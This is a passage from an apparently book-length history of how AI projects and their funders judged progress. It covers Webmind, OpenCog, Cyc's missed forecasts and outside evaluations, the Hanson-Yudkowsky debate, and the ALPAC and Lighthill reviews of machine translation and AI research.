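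The 85–90% figure measured how much of the design the team had turned into code, which indicated progress toward human-level AI only if the design was right. The remaining work was also the hardest to predict. Version 0.5 had hundreds of interacting parameters and was too slow for most products. The team had not been able to test all of the system's processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, although they expected intelligence to come from those combinations.

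The designers were confident partly because they could go through any psychology textbook and explain how their design accounted for each aspect of mind in it. This shows that their theory was broad, but it is weak evidence that the theory was correct, since a designer can assign a module to every ability without knowing how to make any of the modules work.

The schedule was the easiest part to check, because anyone could have tried to talk to version 1.0 when it arrived. But Webmind went bankrupt and did not have the time and money it had planned on, so the missed date is not good evidence against the design.

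Goertzel and some colleagues then started Novamente, which built a new system on similar ideas. In 2008 they released part of its code as the open-source project OpenCog, and in 2014 Goertzel and two co-authors published a two-volume account of the design. This was an improvement on Webmind, which had shown its full manuscript only to selected people who signed a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders could now run the released code and remove parts to see what each one contributed.

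Biomind, a related company, used Novamente's technology to analyse biological data, such as measurements of which genes are active in a cell. In 2006 its researchers and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a study of chronic fatigue syndrome. They looked for combinations of genetic differences that separated 43 patients from 58 people without the illness. Their best rules were right about 76% of the time, compared with 57% for calling everybody healthy.

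That study used an enumerative search, which tries possible rules one after another. This did not require a system with many kinds of memory and learning, so its success was almost no evidence for Novamente's general design. A result would have counted for more if it had depended on several of Novamente's parts working together and had got worse when the researchers removed one. Webmind's products were weak evidence for its AI Engine for the same reason. The company first planned to base them directly on the engine, but found that simpler programs could predict markets and classify texts without most of it.

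### Voss and Yudkowsky

Peter Voss, who ran the company Adaptive A.I., thought general intelligence was mainly the ability to learn anything. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), he proposed starting with roughly the abilities of an animal. His prototype stored patterns from simulated senses in a single network that reorganised itself as it learned. He believed language and abstract thought would need no further basic functions, though he admitted this was controversial.

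Voss left out some of his algorithms because they were proprietary, but he described tests in advance. Programmers may not intervene in any of them. In one, the system watches video and alarm panels in a simulated building. It must learn what is normal just by watching and learn to recognize minor disturbances from examples, then treat everything else as an emergency. In another, it must identify at least a hundred objects by voice and learn new names from a trainer. In a third, it explores a maze and finds out which objects help or hinder it.

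A narrow program could pass any one of these tests, and Voss mentioned a similar monitoring system at MIT. If one unmodified system passed all three, that would be fair evidence that it could learn different kinds of simple task. But the tests would not show that such a system could go on to learn language or abstract thought, which is the most doubtful step in his route.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute, offered a theory without a program. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as many specialised parts that depend on one another, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He compared the parts to organs, because removing a person's heart stops the whole body working rather than making it less efficient.

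Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all of intelligence. He thought researchers had kept reusing search trees and neural networks because these methods work on their own, and had neglected parts that are useful only inside a larger system. Language models are evidence against this diagnosis, because they have gained much of their ability from one fairly simple training procedure applied to very large networks and vast amounts of text.

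He thought that combining many parts works only if they are the right parts, doing the right things in the right way. That is a sensible caution, but a funder still has to find out which parts are right.

| Design | What the public could read | What was missing | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Overview chapters and a dated schedule | The full manuscript | Whether each version arrived and did what the schedule promised |
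| Novamente and OpenCog | Outlines at first, then code and a long description | Evidence that the parts together would produce general intelligence | Whether the code ran and what each part added |
| Voss | Requirements, an outline of the system and planned tests | Some of the main algorithms | Whether one system passed all the tests |
| Yudkowsky | A theory of how minds are organised | A program | Whether the theory fitted what biologists and psychologists knew |

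All four designs had theories behind them, but only OpenCog eventually gave outsiders enough detail to build and run the system, and even that did not prove that it had general intelligence.

### Why an unfinished mind might look useless

Ten years after Webmind's bankruptcy, Goertzel still had no impressive general system. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, gave a reason why this might not matter. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

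1. Human-level AI on a computer of limited power needs many parts that work together, say ten.
2. A system with eight of them is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.
3. For any given task, somebody can write a narrow program that is much simpler than six of the parts and does the task better.
4. So narrow programs will beat an unfinished general system on any test of partial progress.
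5. Poor results on the way are therefore no sign that a team has chosen the wrong path.

They called the first two premises cognitive synergy, and all three together "tricky" cognitive synergy. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they had proved nothing.

Suppose each missing part divides a system's performance by four. With eight parts out of ten, it performs at 1/16 of its final level, or about 6%. With six parts, it performs at 1/256, or about 0.4%, even though the team has finished more than half of the work.

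The second premise is the most doubtful. Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that two thirds of a human brain might not be much use either. Tom Michael, a reader who assessed people with brain injuries, gave this some support. He explained that injuries to different areas can impair abilities such as planning, which need several processes to work together. But people often lose one ability and keep most of the others. After an operation in 1953, a patient known as H.M. could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he scored normally on intelligence tests. A person can live without some parts of a mind, though others are essential, like the heart in Yudkowsky's comparison.

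Goertzel and Wigmore based the third premise partly on their own work. They found it harder to write a part that had to cooperate with the rest of OpenCog than a similar standalone program. This makes it plausible that narrow programs often do better, but not that they always do. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 beat the best earlier systems on most of a set of standard tests, though many of those systems had been specially trained for the test. GPT-4 was still well short of doing everything that people can do. Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that GPT-4 was not built from separate parts like OpenCog's, but then their argument covers only one family of designs, and a funder can prefer approaches that produce useful results along the way.

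The more strongly the argument excuses poor results, the less likely the team is to find the right design by experiment. Suppose each of the ten parts has three plausible designs, only one of which is right. If the team can test every part separately, it needs at most 30 trials. If nothing works until all ten parts are right, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to try.

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, raised a similar worry in the discussion below the post. He thought developers would often get stuck where no small change to the design improved the system. He proposed staying close to human psychology, because evolution had already produced a design that works. Goertzel agreed that the parts were sensitive to small details, but believed careful analysis could produce a good design, which the team would then tune.

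### What poor results would mean

Suppose the argument's premises are true and an investor thinks there is a 2% chance that a design is sound. If a sound but unfinished design has a 95% chance of showing nothing impressive, and an unsound one has the same chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, so poor results leave the investor's estimate at 2%. Goertzel and Wigmore are then right that such results don't count against the design, but the investor still has no evidence in its favour.

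Good results would not help in this example, because sound and unsound designs each have a 5% chance of producing them, so the ratio is again 1. If sound designs are more likely to produce good results, a team that counts such results as evidence for its design must also count their absence as evidence against it, at least slightly. For instance, if sound designs had a 40% chance of producing good results instead of 5%, the absence of good results would lower the estimated chance that the design is sound from 2% to about 1.3%.

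The excuse also applies only while parts are missing. Webmind's version 0.5 had all of its modules, so its builders had to blame its poor performance on other things, such as slowness and bad settings, and they may well have been right. But Yudkowsky expected that the right parts, even in crude form, might already work together as a complete though very stupid mind. If so, a team could build a rough version of every part first, and an investor could reasonably ask to see some general ability at that stage.

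### Many tests, or a record of learning

Goertzel posted some replies from an email list on AGI. Russell Wallace suggested a test made up of many different tasks, since success at one task reveals little about the others. Tim Tyler wanted a machine to generate the tests. Goertzel answered that somebody would still have to decide how much each task counts, and that different weights would put different systems ahead. He also argued that a collection of specialised programs would beat a general system on the average score until the general system was quite advanced.

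Loosemore suggested asking how a system had acquired its skills. One popular test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Loosemore would be impressed only if the same system had learned other skills on the way to that one. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could build in the final skill and have the system reveal it gradually, as if it were learning.

This objection applies to a record that the developers prepared themselves. It is much weaker if outsiders choose what to teach, because the programmer then has to guess which skills to build in. Goertzel himself proposed something similar, giving systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching them learn. He thought this might exclude both narrow programs and collections of them.

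Goertzel's proposal undercuts the claim that narrow programs will win any test, since nobody can write a special program for a task they don't know about. He still expected most general systems to do very badly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump. He did not say how complete a system would have to be, so a team whose system failed could always reply that the system had not reached that level yet.

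### Funding UberTool

Investors have to decide whether to fund a project before any jump in capability arrives. The economist Robin Hanson described this problem in a series of blog posts in November 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that has chosen a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

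If success were worth a trillion dollars to Webmind's investors, they would need only about a 1 in 48,000 chance of it to break even on the $21 million the company raised. But nobody can tell from a description of a design whether the true chance is 1 in 48,000 or 1 in 48 million. Any other company can also promise an equally large prize, so an investor who went by the size of the prize alone would have to fund them all.

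Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson thought the team came closer than any other to the UberTool plan, though Engelbart never claimed it would take over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it extraordinarily productive, even at making tools.

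Hanson concluded that a few important insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a small AI team would be different. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the posts first appeared, thought Engelbart's group had lacked business skill. Under either explanation, a team can be right about the technology and still fail, which is a risk for investors.

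### Judging from the mechanism

Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart's failure revealed much about AI, because Engelbart's tools could speed up typing and editing but could not improve the thinking behind them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. His team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its progress. If it produced 1% of the advances it used, making its own people 50% more productive would speed up its progress by 0.5%. A program that could do the thinking itself and improve how it did so would not have these limits.

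Yudkowsky gave a more general argument for reasoning this way. When people understand every part of a system precisely, they can calculate what it will do, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. When a project resembles many earlier ones, it is safer to assume it will turn out about as well as they did. But when something is really new, people will disagree about which earlier cases are similar. Yudkowsky thought the best anyone can do then is examine the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is very one-sided. For example, he was confident that technology would advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, but he would not predict how much faster.

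Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent theories about unfamiliar things. He preferred ideas, such as those from the economics of growth, that many researchers had already tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that several theories can fit the same history and still imply different futures. He added that Hanson had also made new assumptions in his own model of an economy with intelligent machines, and had left out the possibility of the machines thinking faster than people.

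Yudkowsky was right that an investor can't learn everything from past failures. If one team in a thousand has the right idea, an investor can't find it by studying the other 999 and needs some understanding of how its system works. But his kind of reasoning supports the claim that a program able to improve its own thinking could advance much faster than Engelbart's team, not that Webmind's version 2.0, or any other particular design, would have been such a program.

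Some sceptics had told Yudkowsky that they would not support an organisation that wrote no code. His institute responded by backing OpenCog, but he also complained that this gained it no credibility. He suspected that the lack of code had never been their real reason. They may instead have found that the code resolved fewer of their doubts than they had hoped.

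## Cyc and the promise of results after a threshold

In 1984, after his programs AM and EURISKO had each stopped making useful discoveries, Douglas Lenat moved from Stanford to Austin, Texas, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. A consortium of American technology companies, worried about Japanese competition, paid for the first ten years. Cyc ran from early on, so Lenat had code to show his critics, but he expected its most important ability, learning by reading, to appear only once it held enough knowledge. Until then, poor results would be weak evidence against the plan. Goertzel and Wigmore later made the same argument about unfinished minds.

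Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed a lack of everyday knowledge for two weaknesses of large programs. The first was brittleness, or failure on cases the builders had not foreseen. A medical expert system told of reddish spots on a rusty car might diagnose measles. A person who gets stuck falls back on general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant subject, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army to contain. The second weakness was that adding anything new took a lot of work. People learn by connecting new things to similar things they already know, so a program that knew more should learn faster. Lenat and his colleagues thought earlier learning and language programs had failed to scale up because they started with almost no knowledge.

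Lenat often compared the plan to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc could make some sense of written English. Cyc would read with their help, then on its own, and finally run experiments to discover things nobody knew.

### One assertion about noses

Lenat (1995), in a second article titled *CYC*, gave examples of what his staff entered. One was that you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts. No encyclopedia mentions this, because every reader knows it. In a simplified form of Cyc's logical language, the part about noses might look like this:

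(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (isa ?Y Person) (facing ?X ?Y)) (canSee ?X (NoseOf ?Y)))

The question marks mark variables, so the line means that if X and Y are people and X is facing Y, then X can see Y's nose. A user might ask whether Ann, an accountant, can see the nose of Bob, a surgeon she is facing.

1. Cyc finds assertions that accountants and surgeons are people, and infers that Ann and Bob are people.
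2. It substitutes Ann for ?X and Bob for ?Y. All the conditions hold, which gives an argument for answering yes.
3. It looks for arguments against. The assertion is true only by default, in a context that assumes adequate light and an observer with working eyes. If the user has said that the lights are out, an assertion about total darkness overrides it.
4. It gives the answer and can list the assertions that led to it.

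If Bob is wearing a surgical mask, Cyc will get the answer wrong unless somebody has entered the fact that masks cover noses. Cyc needs an enormous number of such facts, though one general assertion can replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One assertion, that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other, replaced nearly a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat therefore called the exact number of assertions a red herring.

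### Forecasts and dates

The 1985 plan was unusually easy to check. Lenat and his colleagues counted about 400 kinds of article in a one-volume desk encyclopedia and meant to encode one of each, along with the common sense a reader would need to understand it. If they couldn't do this within a few years, they wrote, it would be time to rethink the project. Once those articles were done, a larger staff would enter the rest of the 30,000. Most articles were a paragraph long, so at a paragraph a day the work would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade.

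Cyc's developers also predicted how fast the work would get easier. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. After the first few thousand articles, they expected to need only one new concept for every ten articles. This was a good measure of progress, because the number of new concepts per article could fall only if knowledge entered for earlier articles helped with later ones.

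As another test, they planned to connect Cyc to other programs and measure how much it helped those programs. A poor result wouldn't necessarily have counted against Cyc, because it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and they might just have to wait.

The team soon stopped measuring its progress against the encyclopedia and decided to concentrate on what writers leave unsaid. Around 1990 it adopted a more expressive language and re-entered much of its material. Both changes were sensible, but they left outsiders with no way to compare the results with the original plan.

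| Date | What Lenat expected | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The whole desk encyclopedia in about ten years | In 1995 he reported about a million axioms and gave no count of articles |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to learn by reading | In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" |
| 1995 | Great progress in reading and learning within ten years | In 2006 a Cyc program for turning English into assertions was right about half the time |
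| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | Cyc had about 30 million in the early 2020s |

Lenat made his boldest forecast in a 1990 midterm report with his colleague Ramanathan Guha. Around that time, the two estimated that Cyc held about 0.1% of common sense and would need between 10% and 50% to start learning by itself. To meet the forecast, Cyc would have had to grow at least a hundredfold in five years.

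Such misses should lower a funder's confidence in Lenat's thesis. For example, a funder might give the thesis a 50% chance of being true, and give Cyc a 60% chance of starting to learn by the promised date if the thesis is true and no chance if it is false. A miss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the funder's estimate to about 29%. Three independent misses would lower it to 6%. The estimate should fall by less than that, because the same optimistic man made all the forecasts and the misses were therefore not independent.

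Lenat's estimate of the threshold kept changing. In 1991 he put it at about ten million facts. In 1995 he wrote that the original aim had been a "critical mass" of a million axioms. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, he said it was 95% of the way to the threshold, which implies a total of just under 16 million. His company, Cycorp, reported more than 25 million in 2021, yet in 2023 its staff were still checking every new axiom by hand. Lenat could blame the earlier delays on missing knowledge, but by his own estimate Cyc had enough by then.

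### Pratt's visit

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc in 1994 with a long list of prepared questions. Stoffer (2000) quotes some of them in a student paper titled *CYC*. One was how much taller Tom is than Harry if Tom is three inches taller than Dick and Dick is two inches taller than Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself.

Pratt never got to ask the questions on the list. He watched demonstrations, including one that found pictures by reasoning about their captions, so that a request for someone relaxing brought up men with surfboards. He then had a short session of simpler questions. Finney (2001) summarised what Pratt found in a mailing list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*.

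| Cyc had the fact that | But not that |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| Some planets are larger than others | Each planet has a particular size |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Years later, Pratt told Stanford Magazine, for *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), that Cyc included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. This may be because Cyc had entries for both hunger and starvation, but nobody had entered the link between them. Finney's impression was that most of Cyc's facts went unused, and that its performance depended entirely on whether someone had thought to enter a particular fact.

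Pratt generously wrote that he had expected too much. Robin, a member of the mailing list who was probably Robin Hanson, defended Cyc more strongly. He granted that it was a long way from having most of common sense, but thought it was probably well ahead of every other attempt. He added that if Pratt wanted better measures of progress, he could create some. Finney answered that the real question was whether Cyc was far enough along to be useful. He also thought it a bad sign that the company had not invited Pratt back to see how much Cyc had improved.

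Being ahead of the others meant little, since hardly anybody else was trying. One short session is a small sample, but it is better evidence than the demonstrations because Pratt chose the questions. If Cyc had contained 95% of facts as basic as these, a visitor asking at random would have needed about twenty questions to find one gap. Pratt found several quickly, though he may have followed up on weak spots.

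### The 1998 defence test

Cyc did much better in a formal test in July 1998. The US Defense Department gave the developers of Cyc and about a dozen other systems 300 pages of difficult material to enter, then asked the systems a series of complicated strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc scored higher than all the others combined. The department made Cyc the core of a new research programme on large knowledge bases.

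Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's report. The test rewarded Cyc's skill at combining facts it had and its staff's years of practice at entering them. But common sense consists of knowledge nobody thinks to supply, such as the fact that a masked surgeon's nose is out of sight. A system without it could do well if its builders carefully translated the 300 pages into logic, so a high score was strong evidence of a good reasoning program and a skilled staff, but only weak evidence of common sense. McCarthy's proposed challenge would have been harder to prepare for, because builders would see only an alphabetical list of words beforehand.

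Lenat claimed that a large store of knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add. The department could have tested this claim better by also measuring how much work each team did to prepare. If Cyc's team had needed a tenth of the time that equally skilled rivals took, that would have been good evidence for the claim.

### Why Cyc was hard to evaluate

In 2016 most AI researchers still had little idea what Cyc could do. In *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (2016), a specialist in common-sense reasoning at New York University, reported that the field regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", but he thought the field might be neglecting something valuable. He gave three reasons why nobody had settled the matter.

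Cyc had no particular task, so an outsider who wrote problems for it could not tell which were fair. With a translation program, a judge can look at the translations.

The range of knowledge Cyc was supposed to cover was also unknown. People had entered its assertions by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true, and the more important question was how much was missing. Ten million true assertions would be 10% of common sense if the total were 100 million, but 1% if it were a billion, and nobody knew which was closer. Lenat's own percentages also depended on this unknown total.

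Finally, outsiders depended on Cyc's makers for information about the system. Newcomers found it hard to use and harder to inspect, and the company had published very little. Davis could not find out whether encoding the 400 sample articles was still a goal.

He proposed that outside experts collect problems from several sources, such as the inferences a reader makes in following a short story. For each problem they would ask:

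- Does Cyc contain the knowledge it needs?
- If so, can it draw the conclusion? If it can't, is its reasoning too weak or too slow, or does it prefer a wrong answer?
- If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without spoiling other answers, and could an outsider do it?

These questions would have separated failures of content from failures of reasoning, which a single score can't do. Davis also wanted experts to study one or two subjects in depth and talented beginners to try using the system. He estimated that the evaluation would take four or five experts several months each, plus a couple of months from someone at Cycorp. He also invited the company to pick a task of its own, since Watson had impressed people with a task IBM chose. Ruling out absurd readings of a sentence seemed a natural task for Cyc.

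Cyc's developers later used the system to generate a set of common-sense questions for testing other programs, which gave Davis a partial view of how Cyc worked. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), he worked out the patterns behind the questions. One pattern, about whether an object would be damaged when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 questions. He concluded that Cyc had a huge classification of things and their properties, along with "a random collection of inference techniques".

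### Forty years of work

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 archival history, puts the project's totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu found "no evidence of its general intelligence" and thought the company's secrecy had made matters worse. Cyc had no results on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses looked like ordinary expert systems and database work.

The totals give Lenat's thesis some support. By 2002, according to Stanford Magazine, Cyc had taken 600 person-years and held 1.5 million assertions, or 2,500 per person-year. The remaining 28.5 million took about 1,400 person-years, or roughly 20,000 per person-year. This eightfold increase in speed is what one would expect if knowledge makes it easier to add knowledge. But practice and better tools speed up most kinds of work, and many of the later assertions probably came from customers' written rules, which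 are easier to encode than common sense. Lenat had also promised much more than an eightfold gain, since Cyc was supposed to start doing the reading itself.

The best argument for Cyc is that its customers kept paying for decades, which led Davis to think they must have been reasonably satisfied. One was the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes how doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart). Cyc was meant to return the right patients with a clear chain of reasons for each choice. This is an advantage in medicine, because a doctor can find a faulty step and have it corrected.

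Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer its queries were already in the system. If so, knowledge carried over from one job to the next, which had hardly happened with Schank's programs. This is the most interesting evidence in Cyc's favour, but the figure is the company's own, and it doesn't distinguish common sense from routine classifications that any medical database would have. Some former employees have written online that programmers often solved customers' problems with special-purpose code, but nobody outside the company has been able to check that either.

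Secrecy explains only part of the lack of evidence about Cyc. If the system could learn from books, the company had every reason to let people watch it do so, and could have done this without revealing how it worked. I think Liu's conclusion is right and that Cyc was a useful way of building expert systems that shared some knowledge.

### Content or architecture

People who agreed that Cyc had disappointed disagreed about why. Pratt thought the premise was wrong and that researchers should improve how computers reason instead of filling them with facts. Lenat called this "physics envy" and said that his approach was the only one available until somebody found a simple formula for thought. Yudkowsky had also accused the field of physics envy.

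Hanson took Lenat's side in "I Heart CYC", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO, so Hanson asked him to take seriously what Lenat, its creator, had learned from it, which was that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson granted that people could criticise many of Cyc's design choices, but argued that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, anyone with a better architecture would want to import Cyc's contents. He saw this as another reason to doubt that a small team with a clever design could leap far ahead of everyone else.

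Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had hardly any content to import. He proposed replacing every English name in it with a random symbol, much as McDermott had done with UNDERSTAND. Deep Blue would play chess just as well after this. Cyc would still have a network of symbols, but in his view none of it would be about noses or bread. It also lacked most of what a mind needs, including senses, actions and a proper way to handle probability. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person hears with a random one would ruin that person's conversation too, so the exercise was a poor test of knowledge.

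Hanson's answer is fair but incomplete, because a person who lost all their words could still see a nose and point to it. Cyc had only the connections between its symbols, and Pratt had found that many obvious ones were missing.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the importance of architecture, because it surpassed every earlier Go program without studying any human games. That was strong evidence about Go, where the rules determine who has won and a program can practice by playing itself. Everyday life has no such rules, and language models, the programs that acquired broad everyday knowledge, got it from an enormous amount of human writing. Lenat and Hanson were right that a huge amount of content was essential.

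Lenat was wrong that knowledge had to be entered by hand. He argued in 1995 that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and that a program needed hand-entered knowledge first. RoBERTa later answered most pronoun questions of this kind without hand-entered knowledge. Around January 2023, somebody put Pratt's old list of questions to ChatGPT. It answered in fluent English but wrongly claimed that San Francisco is not west of New York, an error picked out in the forum thread *AI humor of the day*. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cyc's architecture was a dead end, but its replacement succeeded by absorbing far more human content than Cyc ever held.

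Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but saw how to encode and use that knowledge as a separate question. Lenat himself moved partway towards this view in 2023, the year he died, when he conceded that language models were often better than Cyc at understanding English and proposed combining them with Cyc so that formal reasoning could catch plausible but wrong answers.

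## Funders' reviews and numerical targets

Cyc's sponsors kept paying after its team stopped counting encyclopedia articles, but other funders checked more carefully what their money had produced. An American committee on machine translation asked mainly whether the work was useful at the time, a British survey of AI examined whether the field had kept its promises, and ARPA set numerical targets in advance for its speech programme. These tests can give different results, since a programme can break all its promises and still produce something useful, or meet its target with a method that cannot be developed further.

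### The price of a translated page

The US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about ten years when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked how long people would have to wait for Minsky's bets to pay off. The academy published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966).

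The committee accepted two reasons for supporting such research. Either the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's work, or there was a clear promise of cheaper or better translation soon. It found that the agencies had mostly funded the research for the second reason, so it concentrated on whether machines could save them money.

Machine translation could save the government little money. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over the decade on machine translation and related research. There was also no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that hired specialists to translate part-time at home, had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

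The US Air Force ran the largest machine translation service, which handled about 100,000 words of Russian a day. People who knew Russian then corrected the output, because readers had found the uncorrected version unsatisfactory. The committee compared the costs:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Machine translation that people then corrected | $36 |
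| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | about $22 |
| Uncorrected machine translation | about $8 |

The $36 figure for the Air Force's corrected machine translations excluded overheads and the cost of equipment, and a document took 109 days on average. The committee wondered why the Air Force paid more for these translations than it would have paid for human ones, which would have been better and faster.

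Uncorrected output was cheap, but people took about twice as long to read it. The committee therefore worked out the saving on each 1,000 words as follows:

saving = cost of human translation − cost of machine translation − (hourly cost of a reader × number of readers × extra hours each one needs)

With its figures, and N for the number of readers, this gives

saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − ($10 × N × 0.08) = $13.97 − $0.80N

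Machine translation saves $13.17 per 1,000 words if the translation has one reader. The saving falls to 37 cents with 17 readers and becomes a loss of 43 cents with 18. One agency distributed 175 copies of most of its translations, which would mean a loss of more than $120 per 1,000 words if each copy had one reader.

Anybody could repeat this calculation when prices changed, which is an advantage in a review. Its weakest figure is the number of readers. The committee assumed that all 175 recipients read the whole document, yet it also warned that the government might be paying for translations that nobody read. If only one recipient in ten read a document, it would have 17.5 readers, the break-even point. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. In a separate test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension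 than people who read human translations.

### Carroll's ratings

The committee also wanted a reliable way to measure translation quality. One of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages in a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*. He used six English versions of each sentence, three by people and three by machines. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater judged one version of each of the 144 sentences, with sentences from the different translations mixed together.

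Raters first scored how intelligible a sentence was, from 1 for hopeless to 9 for perfectly clear. Carroll measured accuracy indirectly. After studying a translated sentence, the rater saw the Russian original, or a careful translation of it, and scored how much information it added. A high score meant the first translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

| Translation | Average intelligibility, from raters without Russian |
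|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, another quick version | 7.36 |
| Best machine | 5.72 |
| Second machine | 5.50 |
| Third machine | 4.73 |

A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The translations ranked in almost exactly the same order for accuracy. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, thinks Carroll's appendix had as much impact as the main report.

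Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a developer could have made a poor system look good by choosing the examples. Something similar had happened in 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a translation program on simple sentences about subjects such as crude oil and dynamite. The committee called these early results "deceptively encouraging". It printed some of them beside four newer systems' translations of an article about space biology, and the older translations were easier to read.

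Carroll suggested that later researchers could use his scales to see how close machines came to human quality. This would have been a good measure of partial progress in translation, but one set of ratings can't show a trend, and nobody had rated the earlier systems this way. If the best machine had scored 4 in 1960, a score of 5.7 a few years later would have been a reason to continue, but the same score would have suggested that the work had stalled if the best machine had already reached 5.7 in 1960.

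### Whether usefulness was the right test

The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". One objection is that the committee judged research by its present usefulness, a test almost any young technology would fail. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that the current systems were useless without correction. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day become possible and economical, once researchers gained basic knowledge they still lacked.

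The objection is only partly fair. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, whatever it might contribute to translation. Pierce later estimated that this would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on average. Several years before SHRDLU, he wanted large projects because work with "miniature models of language" had proved "seriously deceptive".

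Agencies were more willing to act on the criticism than on the advice to spend. Some people at the academy had feared this and asked Pierce for his statement to prevent it. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, thinks people exaggerate the effect, since work also continued at places such as Wayne State University. The Air Force also kept using machine translation, and in 1970 adopted Systran, a program by a former member of the Georgetown team.

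The committee was right about the immediate prospects, as uncorrected machine translations of general text took decades to become good enough for everyday use. But its cost comparison was evidence about whether to buy machine translation, and could not show whether research on language would eventually lead to machines that translate well, let alone to human-level AI.

### Lighthill's survey

Britain's Science Research Council funded much of the country's university research. By the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading about the field and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey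 with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill thanked about fifty people whose writings or comments had influenced him. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had listed leading Americans such as McCarthy and Minsky only because he had read their papers, without asking for their views.

The survey divides AI into three categories:

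- A stands for advanced automation. It covers machines for specific jobs, such as reading print, translating or working out the structure of a chemical.
- C stands for computer-based research on the central nervous system. It covers models of the brain and mind that scientists can compare with experiments.
- B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covers machines and programs that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job.

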